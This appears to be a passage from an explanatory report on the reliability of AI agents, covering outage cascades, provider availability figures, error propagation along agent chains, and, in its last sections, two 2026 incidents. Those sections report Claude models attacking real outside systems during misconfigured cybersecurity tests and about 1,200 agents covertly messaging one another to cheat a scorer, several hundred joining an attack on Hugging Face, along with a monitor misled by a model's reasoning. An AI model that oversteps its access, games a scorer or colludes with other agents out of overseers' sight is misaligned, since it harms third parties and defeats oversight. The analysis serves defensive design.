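The server management system had used DynamoDB to keep in regular contact with every physical server. When DynamoDB came back, the management system had so many contacts to renew that they expired before it could finish, and it put them back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the repeated work kept the system overloaded after the trigger was gone. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it.

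Wrong outputs then made the outage worse. New servers came into use before their network connections were ready, so some healthy servers failed their health checks and other software removed them from service. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account system if that system failed to respond. That night the account system returned invalid answers instead, and the support site locked out legitimate users. The safeguard covered only missing answers, and an agent is more likely to produce wrong ones.

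AWS has since planned to limit how much capacity failed health checks can remove at once. The airline could similarly cap how many bookings its agent can cancel in an hour. The cap wouldn't prevent the first wrong cancellation, but it would give staff time to notice the error before there were thousands.

### How often model services fail

An agent also depends on the company that runs its model. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (2025), Chu, Talluri and colleagues collected the status reports of eight services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. The table shows the averages for five of these services. The API rows matter most for agents, because an API is the connection that other companies' software uses.

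| Service | Days between incidents | Hours to resolve | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 5.6 | 2.6 | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 4.0 | 3.6 | 99.66% |
| Anthropic API | 5.2 | 2.8 | 99.92% |
| Claude | 4.8 | 3.2 | 99.84% |
| Character.AI | 8.7 | 4.0 | 99.59% |

The official availability figures are higher than the other columns imply, because many incidents didn't make the service unavailable and the calculation counts each minute of a partial outage as only 0.3 minutes. If Anthropic's API had been down for 2.8 hours every 5.2 days, its availability would have been about 97.8%, but all 25 of its outages were partial. Customers using the affected part of the service would have had worse availability than the official figure suggests, and other customers better.

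Microsoft's records give more detail about causes but no failure rate, because the company withheld the actual numbers. Infrastructure problems, such as worn-out chips and network faults, caused 27.2% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, and configuration problems caused 24.5%. Code bugs caused fewer than either. Customers' incorrect use caused 14.1% and operators' errors 12.7%. In one case, a single user's request consumed so many resources that it overloaded the service, and engineers had to limit that user's request rate. An agent stuck in a loop could overload a service in the same way.

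Notebookcheck reported in September 2026 that the companies' status pages showed 90-day availability of 99.64% for ChatGPT (about 8 hours of downtime), 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs (about 1 hour) and 99.4% for Claude's website (about 13 hours). Compared with the earlier study, availability had barely changed for ChatGPT, improved for OpenAI's API and worsened for Claude, though 90 days is a short period. OpenAI's status page also listed its coding agent Codex at 100%, although the company had just acknowledged an outage that kept some users from reaching Codex.

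User reports suggest a much sharper decline. Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, found that days with severe disruption across four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

Ookla counted a day as severe if a service received more than ten times its own median number of reports. This makes services hard to compare, because one that normally gets few reports can pass the threshold with a modest number of complaints. Fast growth could also raise the number of severe days, since the same outage produces more reports when a service has more users. The rise is therefore better evidence that more people were affected than that the services failed eight times as often.

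### Many agents on one provider

Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that is available 99.4% of the time. If their outages were independent, about six agents would be down at any moment. If all 1,000 used one provider and failed only when it did, they would all be down together for about 53 hours a year and all be up the rest of the time. Each company would have the same availability in both cases, so none could discover the shared risk from its own records.

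Using two products from the same provider gives limited protection against outages. Chu and colleagues found that when one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's API had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT had one. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a ChatGPT disruption during which some users also couldn't log in to Codex or its developer platform.

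Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different providers and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. But ChatGPT and Claude had outages on the same day seven times, when about three would be expected by chance. Both companies had more incidents on weekdays, which could explain some of the difference, and their APIs had outages on the same day only once.

A larger overlap came on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages in one morning. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated from the companies' timelines that all three were affected at once for 93 minutes. The worst of the overlap may have been shorter, because OpenAI applied a fix about 34 minutes after its problems began. However, OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors.

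Based on the September availability figures, ChatGPT and Claude would be down together for only about 11 minutes a year if their outages were independent. Outages last hours, so even chance overlaps would be rare and long, and this one could still be chance although it looks suspicious against that average. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected.

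Anthropic may have been one of those partners. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was renting one of SpaceX's data centres for $1.25 billion a month. So two rival models can depend on one supplier of computing power without their customers knowing. No public information confirms that this link, or any other common cause, explains the outages of 3 September.

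Backups can also spread an overload. Suppose two providers each run at 70% of capacity, and half of one provider's customers switch automatically to the other when it fails. The second provider then faces demand equal to 105% of its capacity and may fail too. The airline would be safer if its agent handled only urgent requests during an outage and let the rest wait.

Agents also stop in the middle of tasks. If the model becomes unavailable after the refund agent has paid a customer but before it has recorded the payment, a restarted agent may pay again. The airline can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment tool reject any number it has already processed. When the provider recovers, the airline should restart waiting tasks gradually, because thousands of agents resuming at once could overload it again.

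### Errors passed from agent to agent

A component usually stops if the one before it crashes, but it can continue if it receives a wrong answer. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes several ways wrong answers can spread when models work in sequence. One agent may invent a fact that later agents and tools use without any error signal. An agent may also guess what an ambiguous request means instead of asking, so every later step builds on the guess. And because models often sound certain when they are wrong, later components and people may not check their answers.

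Vinay takes several of these patterns from MAST, Cemri and colleagues' study of how multi-agent systems fail. Vinay's taxonomy explains how errors could spread but doesn't measure how often they do.

A simple calculation shows what would have to be measured. Suppose each agent in a chain turns correct work into wrong work with probability e, and repairs wrong work that it receives with probability c. If a share x of the work is wrong when it reaches an agent, the share that is wrong afterwards is:

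(1 − x) × e + x × (1 − c)

The table uses an e of 2%, so a single agent gets 2% of its work wrong.

| Chance that an agent repairs an error it receives | Wrong after 5 agents | Wrong after 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Errors accumulate along the chain unless agents repair some of them, in which case the share of wrong work levels off at e/(e + c), however long the chain becomes. Here e is the chance that an agent introduces an error into correct work, and c is the chance that it repairs wrong work it receives. The danger of a long chain therefore depends mostly on how well each agent checks what it receives. The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to catch, which is too optimistic when the agents use similar models, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

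Whether an error spreads also depends on its type. Chen and colleagues mention faulty chips that made a model produce gibberish. The next agent would probably notice gibberish, but a plausible mistake would be much easier to miss.

How agents are arranged affects how far an error spreads. Suppose one agent writes a summary of the fare rules each morning and 50 refund agents work from it. If the summary is wrong on 1% of days, the average share of affected refunds may be small, but on those days all 50 agents apply the same wrong rule. If each agent read the original rules itself, its misreadings would affect only its own customers, unless other agents misread the rules in the same way.

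The airline could measure c by inserting 100 known errors into the notes that one agent passes to another and counting how many reach a customer. It should include plausible errors, because a test with only obvious ones would overstate how well the agents catch mistakes.

### One misconfiguration and seven runs

Two sets of incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 show how a common cause can affect many agents. Anthropic found four incidents, across four Claude models and seven runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside company had built all the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

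Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The seven runs therefore shared a cause in the test environment, and treating them as seven independent failures would be misleading. Four of the runs, all with Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same target. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in any of the incidents, so the runs must have gone wrong separately.

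The models responded differently to the open connection, so it doesn't fully explain what happened. One stopped its attack when it realised the systems were real. In a later simulation of a similar test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these simulated results to the real world, but they suggest that the same mistake by an engineer can do more or less damage depending on which model is running.

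Anthropic's follow-up also showed how one model's error can mislead another. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that judged only the actions and their targets wouldn't have been misled in this way.

### Agents that joined in

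In the other case, agents did influence one another. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents in separate test environments found a way to exchange messages and used it to help each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

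The agents' behavior had several common causes. One internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, so many agents probably had similar tendencies. They were taking the same evaluation, and many shared a mistaken belief about how its automatic scorer would treat them. Their environments were also less separate than intended, because all of them could reach a shared internal service.

The agents then spread the behaviour by communicating. One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and posted the first message. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted. Later, one agent found a way to attack Hugging Face, and within hours hundreds of others were using the same method. So many agents are very unlikely to have found it independently in that time.

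A simple model of contagion shows why the shared channel mattered. Suppose an airline agent finds a shortcut that breaks a rule and leaves a note about it. If five other agents read each note, and each has a 10% chance of copying the shortcut and leaving its own note, each agent that uses the shortcut leads to 0.5 more on average. About two agents, or 1/(1 − 0.5), would then use it in total. If the chance is 30%, each leads to 1.5 more, and the shortcut can keep spreading until few agents are left to copy it. On a board that 1,200 agents can read, about 12 would join in after a single message even if each had only a 1% chance of doing so.

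Ordinary software offers only partial precedents for this. Programs that all retry at once can do harm together, but each follows a fixed rule that a programmer wrote and can change. A computer worm spreads by running its own code on each machine, and engineers can stop it by fixing the flaw it exploits. Neither kind of program reads about what others are doing and then joins in for reasons connected with its own task. The closest precedent may be human behavior, such as employees starting to break a rule after they see colleagues get away with it.

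According to the investigators, the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators based this on the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them. Anthropic corrected its first account of the Claude incidents for a similar reason. It had accepted the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation, but further tests made it doubt those statements.

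About 500 of the agents that used the message board didn't join the attack, so using it didn't always lead to joining. To help explain the difference, researchers could give agents the same difficult task in three conditions: with no messages from other agents, with messages about legitimate methods, and with messages about a forbidden method. The group with no messages would show how many agents break the rule without encouragement. This matters because the four Opus 4.7 runs went wrong in the same way with no contact.

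An airline can look for hidden channels between its agents before those results are available. Any file, database or notes field that one agent can write and another can read could carry a harmful shortcut as easily as a useful booking note. Where agents have to share information, the airline could restrict them to fixed fields, such as a flight number and a refund amount, and send free text to a person for review instead.
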